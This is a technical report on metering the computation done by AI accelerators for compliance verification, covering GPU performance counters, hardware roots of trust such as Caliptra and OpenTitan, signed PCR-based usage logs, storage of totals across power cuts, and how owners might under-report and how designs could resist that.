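Nvidia's documentation supports most of this, but not the count of floating-point operations. The company's monitoring tool, Data Center GPU Manager, reads the GPU's hardware counters, and Nvidia's *Profiling* defines what it reports:

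| Metric | What the value means |
|---|---|
| SM activity | Share of time in which a compute core had at least one active group of threads, averaged over all cores |
| Tensor activity | Share of cycles in which the matrix-multiplication units were active |
| FP64, FP32 and FP16 activity | The same for the units that handle each number format |
| Memory bandwidth utilisation | Share of cycles in which data moved to or from the GPU's memory |
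| NVLink and PCIe bandwidth | Bytes per second |

These are all averages over an interval. To estimate total operations, a verifier would multiply the tensor activity by the length of the interval, the clock rate and the number of operations the chip performs in a fully active cycle.

That estimate can be too high. In Nvidia's example test of an A100 GPU, the tensor units were active about 93% of the time and performed about 253 trillion half-precision operations a second. The A100's peak is 312 trillion, so the estimate would be 93% of that, or 290 trillion, which is 15% more than the GPU achieved. The GPU had probably lowered its clock under the heavy load. A meter would have to count actual clock cycles instead of assuming the advertised rate.

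The number format matters more. The same units in an H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit formats and 2 × 10¹⁵ in 8-bit formats. Tensor activity of 100% could mean either rate, so an estimate from that figure alone could be off by a factor of two. SM activity is a worse guide, because it includes threads that are only waiting for data from memory.

Nvidia's hardware must count active cycles for the company to calculate these shares, so it probably keeps a running total from which the averages are calculated. But Nvidia doesn't publish its register specifications, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether those registers would suit a meter.

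### Who controls the counters

Nvidia restricts its counters to administrators by default. Its help page *ERR_NVGPUCTRPERM* traces the restriction to a 2018 security notice about side-channel attacks, in which one GPU user infers what another is doing. The restriction protects users from each other, but in metering the administrator usually works for the owner, who has a reason to under-report.

An administrator can also pause collection with one command, which blanks the readings for every GPU that a copy of the monitoring tool manages until another command resumes it. Nvidia needs this function because its developer tools compete with the monitoring tool for the same counter hardware. An engineer investigating a slow training run would have a good reason to pause collection for an afternoon, and a verifier would have trouble telling that pause from one meant to hide work.

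Some GPUs cannot collect every metric at once. On Nvidia's T4, the tool can collect tensor activity and FP32 activity together, but it must collect FP16 activity separately. It samples each metric part of the time and estimates the rest. This is good enough for finding an idle GPU, but an owner who could predict the sampling schedule might run work when the relevant metric is not being sampled.

A developer tool that takes over the counters can generally choose which events they count. Reassigning a counter would harm a meter as much as resetting it to zero, because the register would keep rising while counting something else. A meter would therefore need its own counters, or a lock that stops anyone from resetting, pausing or reassigning the existing ones. The Caliptra subsystem already locks some of its settings this way. The MCU writes them at boot, and the hardware then blocks changes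 until the next reset.

### A signature on a false number

Suppose a chip performs 8 × 10¹⁹ operations in a day, but its root of trust receives and signs a count of 4 × 10¹⁹. The signature is valid, the certificates lead back to the vendor and the nonce is fresh. These checks prove that a particular key signed the number, but they don't prove that the number is right.

CHIPS Alliance's documents are consistent with this limit. They describe one use of Caliptra as a "signing oracle" for other processors on the chip, a cryptographer's term for something that signs what others submit to it. The Caliptra specification's table of threats and mitigations lists two attacks on the boot measurements that Caliptra stores and reports. Someone could alter a measurement on its way to Caliptra, or the chip itself could send a manipulated one. The current revision, 2.1, leaves the mitigations for these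 measurements blank, although it gives mitigations for the other assets in the table.

The blank may be an unfinished edit, since the specification still contains notes to its editors. But it is hard to see what Caliptra could do about the second attack in passive mode, where the chip's own firmware supplies the measurements. Subsystem mode helps because Caliptra hashes the firmware itself and compares the result with a signed list. Caliptra cannot check a compute count in the same way, because a vendor can calculate the hash of a firmware release in advance but not the number of operations a chip will perform.

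A verifier could still reject impossible figures. A chip with a peak speed of 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second cannot perform more than about 1.7 × 10²⁰ in a day. But this check wouldn't catch an owner who hides work by reporting too little, because any count below that maximum is possible. Comparing the count with energy use or network traffic could narrow the plausible range, if the owner doesn't control those figures too.

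### The host's driver reports the count

In the quickest arrangement to build, the driver on the host computer would read the counters and pass the result to a root of trust for signing. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence already collects similar data through software on the host, without that signature. Any of the candidate designs could sign such a figure, because they need only a way to receive requests.

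The verifier would have to trust the host's operating system, the driver, the monitoring program, the accelerator's firmware and everyone with administrator access. The owner controls most of these. Rohlf argues that an attacker's costs should rise at least in proportion to the number of chips. The cost of using a modified driver does not, because an owner who has written one can copy it to ten thousand servers for almost nothing.

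Petrie and Aarne describe a stronger version, in which the software runs in a trusted execution environment on the CPU and a hardware root of trust attests to the code. They say two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, are working on using this approach to produce credible records of how developers trained a model. The verifier would no longer have to trust the host's operating system, but the readings would still have to cross from the accelerator to the CPU. In a related case, Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated owner might spoof PCIe data that passes through several components. Encrypting the traffic between the CPU and the accelerator, as confidential computing does, would make this much harder.

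### The accelerator's firmware sends the count

A controller inside the accelerator could read the counters and put the result in the root of trust's mailbox. The reading would never leave the chip, so the verifier would have to trust the controller's firmware and any other code that can write to the counters, but not the host. Measured boot would at least identify the firmware, and the verifier could ask whether anyone independent has reviewed it.

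Caliptra in passive mode is not guaranteed a way to check a compute count against the register it came from. The second-generation core can start transfers on the chip's bus, but CHIPS Alliance lets chipmakers leave that connection unused for compatibility with older designs. OpenTitan's Darjeeling cannot make this check through its mailbox.

The Caliptra subsystem can at least restrict who sends a count. The MCU's mailboxes accept requests only from the MCU, a default user and five trusted users that the chipmaker can choose. Any other block that tries gets an error. The chipmaker could make the controller that reads the counters one of the five trusted users, so that a compromised video decoder, for example, could not submit its own count. This would not help if the counting firmware had a bug.

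The sender also decides when to send readings. A root of trust could set a deadline and mark any interval without a reading, but it would need a reliable clock. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Hardware Specification*, the rest of the chip configures the frequency of Caliptra's timers. A wrong setting would make the timers run fast or slow, and a deadline could fall late undetected. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) outlines hardware for checking compliance that includes a real-time clock with tamper detection.

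### The root of trust reads the register

A root of trust with access to the chip's internal bus can read a counter like any other register, without relying on the accelerator's firmware to deliver the count. The verifier still has to trust the metering code, the counter circuit, the bus and the vendor's list of which address holds which counter. Much of this is fixed in silicon, so the owner would have to find a flaw or alter the hardware to falsify the count.

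The Caliptra subsystem offers two ways to do this. The MCU can read the register directly. The Caliptra core's processor cannot, because its memory map covers only its own memory, its cryptographic blocks and its interface to the chip. It would have to use the core's engine for copying data:

1. The core's firmware writes the number of bytes to read (4 for a 32-bit register) and the counter's address into the engine's settings.
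2. It directs the result to its own processor and switches off the engine's write function.
3. It sets a "go" bit, and the engine requests the data over the chip's bus.
4. The value arrives in a buffer. The firmware copies it out and checks for errors.

The count would then bypass the MCU and go straight to the processor that directs the use of the signing keys. CHIPS Alliance expects the core's firmware to know which addresses the engine may use, but that firmware is meant to be the same in every chip, and the counters are at different addresses in different accelerators. If the MCU supplied the address, a compromised MCU could give the address of a register that hardly ever changes. The vendor could put the addresses in a signed manifest instead, but the Caliptra project would probably have to extend the manifest format and the firmware.

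Caliptra's processor can also read only 32 bits at a time, so a 64-bit counter takes two reads. If the counter advances between them, the total can be wrong. For example, the firmware might read the low half of a cycle counter when it is at its maximum, 4,294,967,295, and the high half is zero. When the counter next advances, the low half returns to zero and the high half becomes 1. The firmware then reads that 1, combines it with the old low half, and gets a total almost 4.3 billion cycles too high.

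A second later, the firmware takes a correct reading, which is lower than the false one. If the metering code treats every drop as a counter overflow, it adds 2⁶⁴ cycles, or about 292 years of work at 2 GHz. Firmware usually avoids this by reading the high half, the low half and then the high half again, and starting over if the high half has changed. A chipmaker could also add a register that copies the whole counter at one instant.

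Of the two OpenTitan designs, only Darjeeling could read the registers itself, through its control-network port. AMD's Secure Processor and Nvidia's GSP may already have suitable access, but neither company appears to document it.

### A separate processor watches the data

In the strongest version of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (FlexHEG), Petrie and Aarne place an auditable "Guarantee Processor" on the path that data takes into and out of the accelerator, and put a secure enclosure around the hardware. The verifier would have to trust the Guarantee Processor and the enclosure, but not the accelerator's internal operation, including its own counters.

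The Guarantee Processor would have to work out the number of operations from what passes through it. This is feasible because AI models consist largely of matrix multiplications. Multiplying an n × m matrix by an m × p matrix takes about 2nmp operations, or about 1.4 × 10¹¹ for two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices. The processor can calculate the total if it has the accelerator's program and input sizes. The *flex HEGs memo* suggests requiring the accelerator's instructions to pass through the compliance processor before loading.

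Watching the data without the instructions could miss a lot of computing, because a chip could run a small program for hours on data it already held, with almost nothing crossing the boundary. Hiding the training of a large model this way would be difficult, because thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly. But how much computing any single chip did would be uncertain.

Neither Caliptra nor OpenTitan, the suggested starting points for the Guarantee Processor, could inspect the accelerator's traffic on its own. The processor in OpenTitan's Darjeeling design handles 32 bits at a time, so at 1 GHz it could examine at most 4 gigabytes a second, while an H100's NVLink connections can carry 900 gigabytes a second. Dedicated hardware would have to inspect the data while the root of trust held the keys and signed the results.

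Petrie and Aarne see the network interface controller, which connects an accelerator to the datacenter's network, as a promising place for that hardware. Third parties might be able to modify it without the accelerator maker's involvement. Another option is to plug a Guarantee Processor into a spare PCIe slot and let it read the accelerator's memory, but Nvidia's confidential-computing mode currently blocks this access.

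As a rough guess, Petrie and Aarne put the acceptable cost increase at 1–2% in typical cases, 5% if regulations require it and 20% with high-level support. Ansari points out that nobody has published an estimate of how much performance an accelerator would lose if all its traffic passed through another processor. He also notes that a single guarantee processor is easier to protect physically than many small parts, but creates a single point of failure.

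Petrie's embedded off-switches instead spread thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block keeps its own allowance, which falls as the chip works, and can stop the logic it controls. According to Ansari, each would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks instead of one path. However, the blocks would be exposed, with no shared protective boundary, and they would not report a total.

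### Where each candidate stands

| Design | Likely path for a count | What the verifier would have to trust beyond the root of trust |
|---|---|---|
| Caliptra, passive mode | Mailbox | Firmware on the chipmaker's controller |
| Caliptra, subsystem mode | Bus, through the MCU or the core's copying engine | The counters and the chip's internal wiring |
| OpenTitan Earl Grey | Messages from the accelerator's firmware over the circuit board | That firmware and the board's wiring |
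| OpenTitan Darjeeling | Bus if the chipmaker attaches the counters, otherwise the mailbox | The counters and wiring, or the sender's firmware |
| AMD's Secure Processor | Possibly the bus, otherwise another controller's firmware | AMD's undocumented access to the counters |
| Nvidia's GSP and SEC2 | Possibly the bus to the GSP, then a handover to SEC2 | Nvidia's undocumented access to the counters, and the handover |

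Ansari recommends that regulators use existing counters in the near term where cloud companies cooperate, and keep enclosed guarantee processors for agreements that need more assurance. This seems sensible, but the companies would have to leave the counters running and unaltered, as well as install the software.

### How often to read a counter

A counter with b bits that rises r times a second returns to zero every 2ᵇ/r seconds. At a clock speed of 2 GHz and a peak of 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, the limits are:

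| Counter | Time until it returns to zero |
|---|---|
| 32-bit, clock cycles | 2.1 seconds |
| 48-bit, clock cycles | 39 hours |
| 64-bit, clock cycles | 292 years |
| 64-bit, operations | 2.6 hours |
| 32-bit, trillions of operations | 25 days |

A meter can correct its count if the counter returns to zero once between readings, but not if it does so twice. For example, if a 32-bit cycle counter reads 4,000,000,000 and one second later reads 1,705,032,704, the difference is negative, so the meter adds 2³² and gets the correct count, 2 billion cycles.

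If the second reading comes after three seconds instead, the counter has advanced by 6 billion cycles, returned to zero twice, and reached 1,410,065,408. The same correction gives about 1.7 billion cycles, so the meter misses 72% of the work. An owner who could delay each reading by two seconds could therefore hide most of the work without tampering with the counter.

Nvidia's monitoring tool takes a reading every second by default and can do so every 100 milliseconds, which is fast enough to catch a 32-bit cycle counter before it wraps, as long as nothing interrupts the readings. A 48-bit counter is much safer because it would not wrap during a firmware update or while the mailbox is busy. Counting every operation individually would overflow a 64-bit counter in under three hours, but the chip could count in larger units. A 32-bit counter that rises once per trillion operations needs a reading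 only every few weeks, and the rounding error is at most half a millisecond of work at full speed.

### Accelerators with several dies

Many large accelerators have several dies in one package. AMD's MI455X has eight compute dies, and Nvidia's Blackwell datacenter GPUs have two. If only one die contains the root of trust, counts from the others have to cross the links between dies to reach it.

CHIPS Alliance requires the Caliptra subsystem to support loading and running firmware across chiplets from the first power-on, but the specification doesn't explain how to read counters on another die. Caliptra's copying engine accepts 64-bit addresses, so a chipmaker could in principle give the counters on every die addresses on one shared network. The verifier would then also have to trust the links and the circuitry that directs each request to the right die.

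Mailboxes would be more awkward because an MCU mailbox accepts five trusted users, fewer than the MI455X's eight compute dies. The chipmaker might need another controller to collect the counts first, and the verifier would have to trust that controller's firmware too.

Even eight dies would produce little data, but if one die's counts never arrived, an evenly loaded chip would appear to have done an eighth less work. The root of trust therefore needs a list of the dies that should report. Manufacturers often sell chips with faulty blocks switched off, so the list should come from the individual chip's fuses, not the product's data sheet.

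One die might also reset after an error, returning its counters to zero while the other dies kept running. If the meter treated this as an overflow, it would add work that never happened. Each die would need to report its counter values and how many times it had reset.

A root of trust on every die, as in Rivos's design, would shorten the paths again. Each one could read the counters on its own die and send an authenticated total to a main root of trust. The *flex HEGs memo* proposes something similar for compliance processors on different devices, which would authenticate messages with a group key that they keep renewing. Dies in one package could use a simpler scheme, because the group never changes and the manufacturer could install the keys at the factory. Eight blocks the size of Caliptra would occupy less than 8 square millimetres.

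## How would a count become a signed record that outlasts a power cut?

Caliptra is the best documented of the candidates, and its published commands can build a chain of usage records and sign it for a verifier. They cannot keep a running total through a power loss, because Caliptra's only permanent storage is write-once fuses. The example below assumes that Caliptra is in subsystem mode, a metering application runs on the MCU, and the accelerator's count is correct.

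### Recording a minute of work

Caliptra has 32 PCRs of 384 bits each. CHIPS Alliance reserves PCRs 0 to 3 for measurements of Caliptra's own firmware and PCR 31 for hashes that other parts of the chip deposit. The EXTEND_PCR command can add to PCRs 4 to 30. A meter could use one of these 27 registers, or one for each die of a large accelerator.

Suppose the meter uses PCR 10 and makes one record a minute. The commands come from CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Runtime Firmware v2.0.1*:

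1. The metering application adds the latest counter readings to its running total. It may need to read the counters every second or so, to catch any that overflow.
2. At the end of the minute, it writes a record of two 64-bit numbers: the minutes since the chip started and the total since then. The record takes up 16 bytes.
3. The MCU sends the record to Caliptra for hashing. This takes two commands, CM_SHA_INIT and CM_SHA_FINAL.
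4. The MCU sends the resulting hash back with EXTEND_PCR and the number 10, and Caliptra extends PCR 10 with it.
5. The MCU sends the unhashed record to the host computer, which adds it to a log.

According to CHIPS Alliance, Caliptra needs about 3.8 microseconds to hash a short message at 400 MHz, so steps 3 and 4 would take under 10 microseconds of hashing per minute, plus the time to pass data through the mailbox.

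### Answering a verifier

The verifier sends a 32-byte nonce, which the MCU passes to Caliptra in a QUOTE_PCRS command. Caliptra's hardware hashes all 32 PCRs together with the nonce and signs the result. One version of the command uses an elliptic-curve signature and the other uses ML-DSA, a post-quantum scheme. The sizes of the fields that CHIPS Alliance lists add up as follows:

| Part of the quote | Elliptic curve (bytes) | ML-DSA (bytes) |
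|---|---|---|
| Checksum and status code | 8 | 8 |
| Values of all 32 PCRs | 1,536 | 1,536 |
| Nonce | 32 | 32 |
| Reset counters | 128 | 128 |
| Hash that Caliptra signed | 48 | 64 |
| Signature | 96 | 4,628 |
| Total | 1,848 | 6,396 |

Because the quote covers every PCR, one signature ties the usage records to the firmware that was running. PCRs 2 and 3 reflect Caliptra's runtime firmware. PCR 31 should reflect the MCU's firmware, including the metering application, if the chip deposits that firmware's hash there.

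The verifier checks the certificates, signature, nonce and firmware PCRs as it would for any quote. The usage records need two more steps:

1. The verifier replays the log. Starting from zero, it hashes each record, extends a simulated PCR with the hash, and compares the final value with PCR 10 in the quote.
2. It checks that the minute numbers rise by one each time, that the total never falls, and that no increase exceeds the chip's peak speed.

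The chip may add a record while the host is still collecting the log, so the log can contain a record or two that the quote doesn't cover. The verifier can accept the part that matches PCR 10 and leave the newest records until the next quote.

According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Runtime Firmware v2.1*, the ML-DSA version returns its 64-byte hash with the bytes reversed and signs it in that form. A verifier who recomputed the hash with standard software but didn't reverse the bytes would reject every genuine quote.

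### What deletion, reordering and a missing minute look like

The toy hash from the start of this report shows how replay works. It multiplies the old value by 31, adds the new one and keeps the remainder after division by 997. Suppose the chip makes four records, with totals in trillions of operations and invented hashes:

| Minute | Total | Hash of the record | PCR 10 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
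| 1 | 84,000 | 205 | 205 |
| 2 | 175,000 | 618 | 991 |
| 3 | 187,000 | 77 | 888 |
| 4 | 275,000 | 940 | 552 |

The chip signs a quote with 552 in PCR 10. The owner controls the host and can send any log, but only the original one replays to 552:

| Log that the host sends | Result of the replay |
|---|---|
| All four records | 552 |
| Minute 3 deleted | 754 |
| Minutes 2 and 3 swapped | 907 |
| Minute 3 rewritten, so that its hash is 312 | 858 |
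| Minute 4 left off the end | 888 |

Replaying the log doesn't reveal a minute that the chip never recorded. Suppose a firmware update kept the MCU busy during minute 3. PCR 10 then goes straight from 991 to 754, the chip signs 754, and a log of minutes 1, 2 and 4 replays correctly. The same log would fail if the chip had recorded minute 3 and someone had deleted the record.

The verifier would still notice the missing minute, because the minute numbers jump from 2 to 4. The total rises by 100,000 trillion operations across the gap, so the record for minute 4 includes the work from minute 3. The verifier can't tell only how that work was divided between the two minutes. If the accelerator's counters had reset during the gap, or overflowed more than once, some of the work would also be missing from the total.

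A failed replay doesn't show which record was altered. Regular quotes narrow the search, because each one records the value of PCR 10 at a known point. With a quote every hour, the verifier can narrow a fault to one hour and resume the replay from the next quote.

### Who keeps the log

Caliptra logs the PCR extensions it makes itself at boot, but CHIPS Alliance excludes extensions made with EXTEND_PCR from that log. The meter's log therefore has to be kept elsewhere, most obviously on the host.

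The owner can keep the log because they cannot change it without causing a mismatch. CHIPS Alliance makes the same argument about the log of Caliptra's firmware updates, which it says nobody needs to keep secure.

The owner can still lose or destroy the log. Nobody can recover the records from a PCR value, so losing even one prevents the verifier from replaying the interval between two quotes. Each record in the example therefore contains the running total instead of the latest increase, so the next record to arrive intact includes the work from the lost one.

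The MCU could keep a second copy, since a day of records takes up only 23 KB. But CHIPS Alliance's *External Mailbox (MCI Mailbox) Commands Spec* gives other parts of the chip commands to read and clear the MCU's logs. The second copy would help if the host crashed, but not if the owner controlled a part of the chip that could send the clearing command.

### The unsigned reset counters

The quote includes a reset counter for each PCR, but the signature covers only the PCR values and the nonce. Anyone who handles the quote on its way to the verifier could change the counters without invalidating the signature.

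An unsigned counter can be safe if the PCR depends on it. CHIPS Alliance describes a component of the chip that starts with firmware A, resets once, updates to firmware B and then resets twice more. Caliptra extends the PCR with the component's measurement each time, so the sequence is A, A, B, B, B. The log contains only the two firmware versions and when each began, and the verifier uses the reset counter to fill in the repeats. If someone lowers the counter by one, the verifier calculates A, A, B, B and gets a value that doesn't match the PCR.

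A meter wouldn't get this protection automatically. If the number of resets matters, the metering application should put it in the record, where the PCR and the signature both cover it.

### Who else can extend the meter's PCR

CHIPS Alliance restricts STASH_MEASUREMENT, the command that writes to PCR 31, to the chip's one high-privilege requester. It states no such restriction for EXTEND_PCR, so any block that is allowed to use Caliptra's mailbox can probably extend PCR 10.

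A compromised block could add random values to PCR 10. The host would have no matching records, so every later replay would fail until the next quote gave the verifier a new starting point. These failures could make an honest owner look dishonest, and a dishonest owner could blame them on a technical fault.

Forging a whole history would be harder, because the MCU's genuine records would still be in the chain and the totals would conflict. The attacker would also have to stop the MCU from using the mailbox, perhaps by holding the mailbox lock.

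The chipmaker could prevent both attacks by letting only the MCU use Caliptra's mailbox. The verifier could check this, because Caliptra's runtime firmware hashes the list of permitted users when it starts and includes the hash in the certificates it issues for other parts of the chip.

Caliptra's firmware can also clear a PCR, so a faulty firmware release could erase the meter's chain. None of the published runtime commands appears to let the rest of the chip do this. According to CHIPS Alliance, the firmware can set a lock that prevents clearing until the next power cycle, and a metering design should use it.

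### Why the meter needs its own key

The meter could skip the PCR and sign each record directly. A signed record would be much smaller than a quote, and the verifier would not need a log. But the signing command that the MCU exposes to the rest of the chip is unsafe for this purpose.

The command, MC_ECDSA_SIGN, accepts a 48-byte hash and returns a signature. The MCU cannot tell what the hash represents, since a hash reveals nothing practical about its input. Suppose the meter signed its records with the same key. A compromised controller with access to the MCU's mailbox could then forge one:

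1. It writes a record with a total of 87,000 instead of the true 187,000 and adds the verifier's nonce.
2. It hashes the two together.
3. It sends the hash to the MCU with MC_ECDSA_SIGN.
4. The MCU has Caliptra sign the hash and returns the signature.

The false record would have a valid signature from the right chip, and nothing in it would differ in form from a genuine one.

QUOTE_PCRS avoids this problem because Caliptra's hardware calculates the hash from the PCRs instead of accepting one from the requester, and uses it for one signature only. An attacker can request any number of quotes, but each will contain the true value of PCR 10.

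For direct signing, the meter needs a key that no other requester can use. Caliptra can provide one through the DICE Protection Environment (DPE), its service for deriving keys on behalf of other parts of the chip. DPE groups measurements into contexts, each of which belongs to one requester. According to CHIPS Alliance, a signing key depends on these inputs:

- a secret that Caliptra derives from its runtime firmware
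- a label that the requester chooses
- the measurements in the context, along with a four-character type and the identity of the requester for each one

A compromised video decoder could not obtain the MCU's key by copying the key's label, because the requester's identity would be different. But when the MCU handles MC_ECDSA_SIGN, the MCU itself makes the request to Caliptra. The MCU's firmware therefore has to give the meter a separate label or context that it never uses for outside requests.

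A separate context would be better than a separate label, because the certificate fields that CHIPS Alliance lists include the type of each measurement but not the label. If the meter's context had its own type, the verifier could tell from the certificate that a key belonged to the meter.

### Data and signing time

If 100,000 chips each sent a quote every minute, the verifier would receive 144 million quotes a day, totaling about 266 GB with elliptic-curve signatures or 921 GB with ML-DSA. The ML-DSA traffic would average less than 11 MB a second, which is trivial for a datacenter network, but storing all of it would take about 336 TB a year.

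The host doesn't need to send most of an elliptic-curve quote, because the verifier already knows the firmware PCRs and can calculate PCR 10 from the log. Sending only the 16-byte record and the 96-byte signature would reduce the daily total from 266 GB to 16 GB. With ML-DSA, the total would still be about 669 GB, because the signature accounts for most of the quote.

Asking for fewer quotes saves more. A PCR covers every earlier record since the chip started, so one quote an hour protects all 60 records in that hour. The daily total, including the records, would be about 7 GB with elliptic-curve signatures or 18 GB with ML-DSA. But if a chip lost power, the verifier's latest quote could be up to an hour old.

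Signing should be fast enough for a quote every minute. Based on the hashing speeds CHIPS Alliance publishes, Caliptra's hardware would take about 3 microseconds to hash the 32 PCRs and the nonce. Signing would probably take a few milliseconds. Even if it took 100 milliseconds, a quote a minute would occupy Caliptra less than 0.2% of the time. The verifier would have to check about 1,700 signatures a second for the whole fleet, which one server could do.

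### What a power cut erases

A power cut clears both the PCRs and the MCU's working memory, so the next record starts again from zero.

An update to Caliptra's own firmware does less damage than a power cut. The hardware resets only the processor and leaves the registers as they were, so PCR 10 keeps its value.

If Caliptra's firmware detects that a reset interrupted an operation, it disables attestation because its internal state may be corrupt. Other parts of the chip can also request this with the DISABLE_ATTESTATION command, and CHIPS Alliance states no restriction on which parts may send it. The chip can keep working, but CHIPS Alliance expects all its attestations to fail until a full restart, which also clears the PCRs. The verifier would then lose the record of all work since its last valid quote.

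To keep a total through all this, the meter needs to store it somewhere that survives.

### Fuses

A fuse bit can change from 0 to 1 but never back. Caliptra's fuse map has a 128-bit field for the firmware's security version, which allows 128 steps if each step uses one bit. CHIPS Alliance requires at least 64 steps for such counters and expects vendors to use the steps sparingly.

A meter would need a separate field. A 128-bit field would run out in just over two hours if the meter burned one bit a minute, or in about four months if it burned one a day.

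The meter could instead burn a fuse after a fixed amount of work. A chip with a peak of 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second can do at most about 3.2 × 10²³ in five years, so each of 128 fuses would represent 2.5 × 10²¹ operations, or 14 days at full speed. But progress towards the next fuse would be kept in ordinary memory and lost at each restart, so an owner who restarted the chip every 13 days would never burn one.

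Larger one-time memories help only a little. Even if a meter could use all 16 KiB of the one-time memory in OpenTitan's Darjeeling, burning one bit a minute would use it up in 91 days.

### Flash memory

OpenTitan's Earl Grey can rewrite its flash, so it can save the total itself every minute. If the meter set aside 64 KiB of flash and wrote 16 bytes a minute, it would fill the space in just under three days and then have to erase it. Flash typically wears out after about 10,000 erasures, so the space would last more than 70 years.

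The firmware must also cope with a power cut in the middle of a write. It can write each new total to an empty location, with a checksum, and erase old totals only after the new one is complete. Such a power cut then loses the record of one minute of work instead of the whole total.

The drawback is that the integrated designs, Darjeeling and Caliptra, have no flash of their own.

### Storage outside the chip

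Caliptra could protect a total that the MCU saves in ordinary flash on the circuit board. Its CM_DERIVE_STABLE_KEY command derives a secret key that is the same after every restart. The MCU would use the key to calculate an authentication code for the total, save the code with the total, and check it at the next start. Most of Caliptra's other mailbox keys would not work here, because Caliptra encrypts them with a random key that changes at each reset.

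The owner could not edit the saved total without invalidating the code, but could copy the flash on Monday, use the chip all week, cut the power on Friday and restore Monday's copy. The old total has a valid code, so the check would pass and the week's work would go uncounted. To prevent this, the chip would need a counter that only goes up, and the fuses that could provide one allow few updates.

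The stable key depends on 32 bytes that the requester supplies, and CHIPS Alliance does not say whether Caliptra also mixes in the requester's identity. If it doesn't, another block that knew those bytes might be able to derive the same key and forge a saved total.

A TPM on the board could help, because TPMs can have counters that only go up and survive a power cut. The meter would have to be the only thing able to update the total, and Caliptra can restrict access to data in a TPM with one of its DPE keys. But that key depends on the sequence of firmware updates since the chip started, and CHIPS Alliance points out that the sequence changes at a restart. A chip that moved from firmware A to B to C while running will start directly with C next time and get a different key. The chip can predict the new key and prepare for it before a planned restart, but not before a sudden power cut.

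### A total that the verifier keeps

In the simplest design, the chip reports only its total since it last started, and the verifier adds up the totals from each period. The chip then needs no permanent memory for the total, and the owner cannot alter the verifier's copy.

The verifier has no record of what the chip did between its last quote and the power cut. With one quote a day, 100,000 chips running at 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second could do 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations between quotes, which is more than the EU AI Act's threshold for a whole training run. With one quote a minute, they could do 1.2 × 10²². An owner who cut the power every minute to hide that work would get no useful training done, because restarting a large job takes much longer than a minute.

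But these limits hold only if the verifier treats a missing quote as a problem. If a chip can send no quotes for a week without consequences, its owner can hide a week of work.

### Why silence is ambiguous

A chip that sends nothing might be off, broken, in transit, disconnected from the network or hard at work for an owner who is blocking its messages. The verifier cannot tell which from the silence alone. What arrives later can help:

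| What happened | What the verifier receives afterwards | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The network failed but the meter kept working | A log that covers the gap and matches PCR 10 | Nothing |
| The MCU missed some samples | A valid log with missing minute numbers and a total that includes the work | When the chip did the work |
| Something disabled attestation | Quotes that fail verification, then a chain that starts from zero | All the work since the last valid quote |
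| The chip lost power | A chain that starts from zero | How long the chip worked after its last quote |
| The owner started the chip, used it and switched it off again without reporting | A chain that starts from zero | The whole unreported session |
| The owner scrapped, sold or hid the chip | Nothing | Everything since the last quote |

In three of these cases, the verifier gets a chain that starts from zero. The chip's uptime doesn't distinguish these cases because it covers only the current session.

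A counter of power-ups would expose an unreported session. If the verifier last saw the counter at 41 and it is now 43, the chip has started twice since then, and one of those sessions was not reported. Fuses suit this counter better than a running total, because a datacenter chip may restart only a few times a month. But an owner could use up a 128-bit field by restarting the chip repeatedly, so the verifier would need a rule for what happens next. The counter also would not show how long a session continued after its last quote.

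The verifier could also assume that a chip that stops reporting is running at full speed, so its owner would gain nothing by blocking reports or cutting the power. But it would then also count work that never happened when honest owners' chips were off for repair. If 2% of a fleet of 100,000 chips were offline at any time, the verifier would add about 3.5 × 10²³ false operations a day, or about 10²⁵ a month. Owners would need a way to show that a chip was off, such as an inspection or a record of the building's power use.

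The embedded off-switch design removes the ambiguity, because a chip that stops reporting could have done no more computation than its last licence permitted. But many owners who would accept a meter might refuse a chip that somebody else can stop.

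## How well is each design isolated from the accelerator and from the chip's owner?

Software elsewhere on the accelerator could attack a meter, such as a compromised controller that tries to read the signing key or submit a false record. The chip's owner, who has physical access to it, could also attack the meter to get a lower count. Roots of trust are fairly well protected against other software on the chip but weaker against the owner, because their designers mostly assumed the owner would not attack them.

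### Isolation from software on the same chip

CHIPS Alliance requires Caliptra to run on a dedicated processor that other components cannot access. Those components communicate with it only through the mailbox and a set of registers. In subsystem mode, the MCU must also support two privilege levels and memory protection. A chipmaker could use these to separate a metering application from the code that handles firmware updates.

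Caliptra's keys have stronger protection than its code. They all derive from a secret stored in encrypted form in the chip's fuses. At power-on, the hardware decrypts the secret, derives the first keys from it and erases the decrypted copy. The most sensitive keys stay in a key vault, where firmware can have the hardware use them but cannot read them.

CHIPS Alliance designs Caliptra to protect its most valuable secrets even from an attacker who controls all the updatable code on the chip, including Caliptra's own privileged firmware. A usage total could not have this protection, because updatable firmware has to calculate it. Someone who took over the metering code could get false totals signed but could not extract the device secret. Once the vendor fixed the flaw that allowed the takeover, DICE would give the chip a new signing key.

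Every request on the chip's internal bus carries a number that identifies its sender, and Caliptra ignores mailbox requests from senders that are not on its list. This works only if no block can use another block's number. According to CHIPS Alliance, the hardware attaches the MCU's number without involving the MCU's firmware. For the other blocks, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Integration Specification* requires the chipmaker to make the numbers unique. If the chipmaker failed to do this, another block, such as a video decoder, might be able to use the MCU's number. The specification also strongly recommends fixing the list before any updatable code runs.

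Debugging is another way to attack the meter, because it lets an engineer stop a processor and inspect its memory. When someone unlocks debugging on a production chip, Caliptra's hardware clears the key vault and replaces the device secret with a publicly known value. An owner who unlocked debugging would therefore lose the ability to sign genuine records. Only a full restart can lock the chip again. But Caliptra detects the change through wires that the rest of the chip drives, so the chipmaker has to connect them correctly. The accelerator might also keep computing after its meter loses its key.

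The other designs also have separate processors, but their public documentation varies:

| Design | What separates it from the accelerator's software | Main weakness for a meter |
|---|---|---|
| Caliptra, passive mode | Own processor, memory and key vault; list of permitted requesters | The metering code would run outside it, on the chipmaker's controller |
| Caliptra, subsystem mode | The same, plus the MCU's own memory and fixed bus number | The MCU also manages resets and security policy, so a bug there could affect the meter |
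| OpenTitan Earl Grey | A separate chip | One processor runs both the applications and the code that directs the keys |
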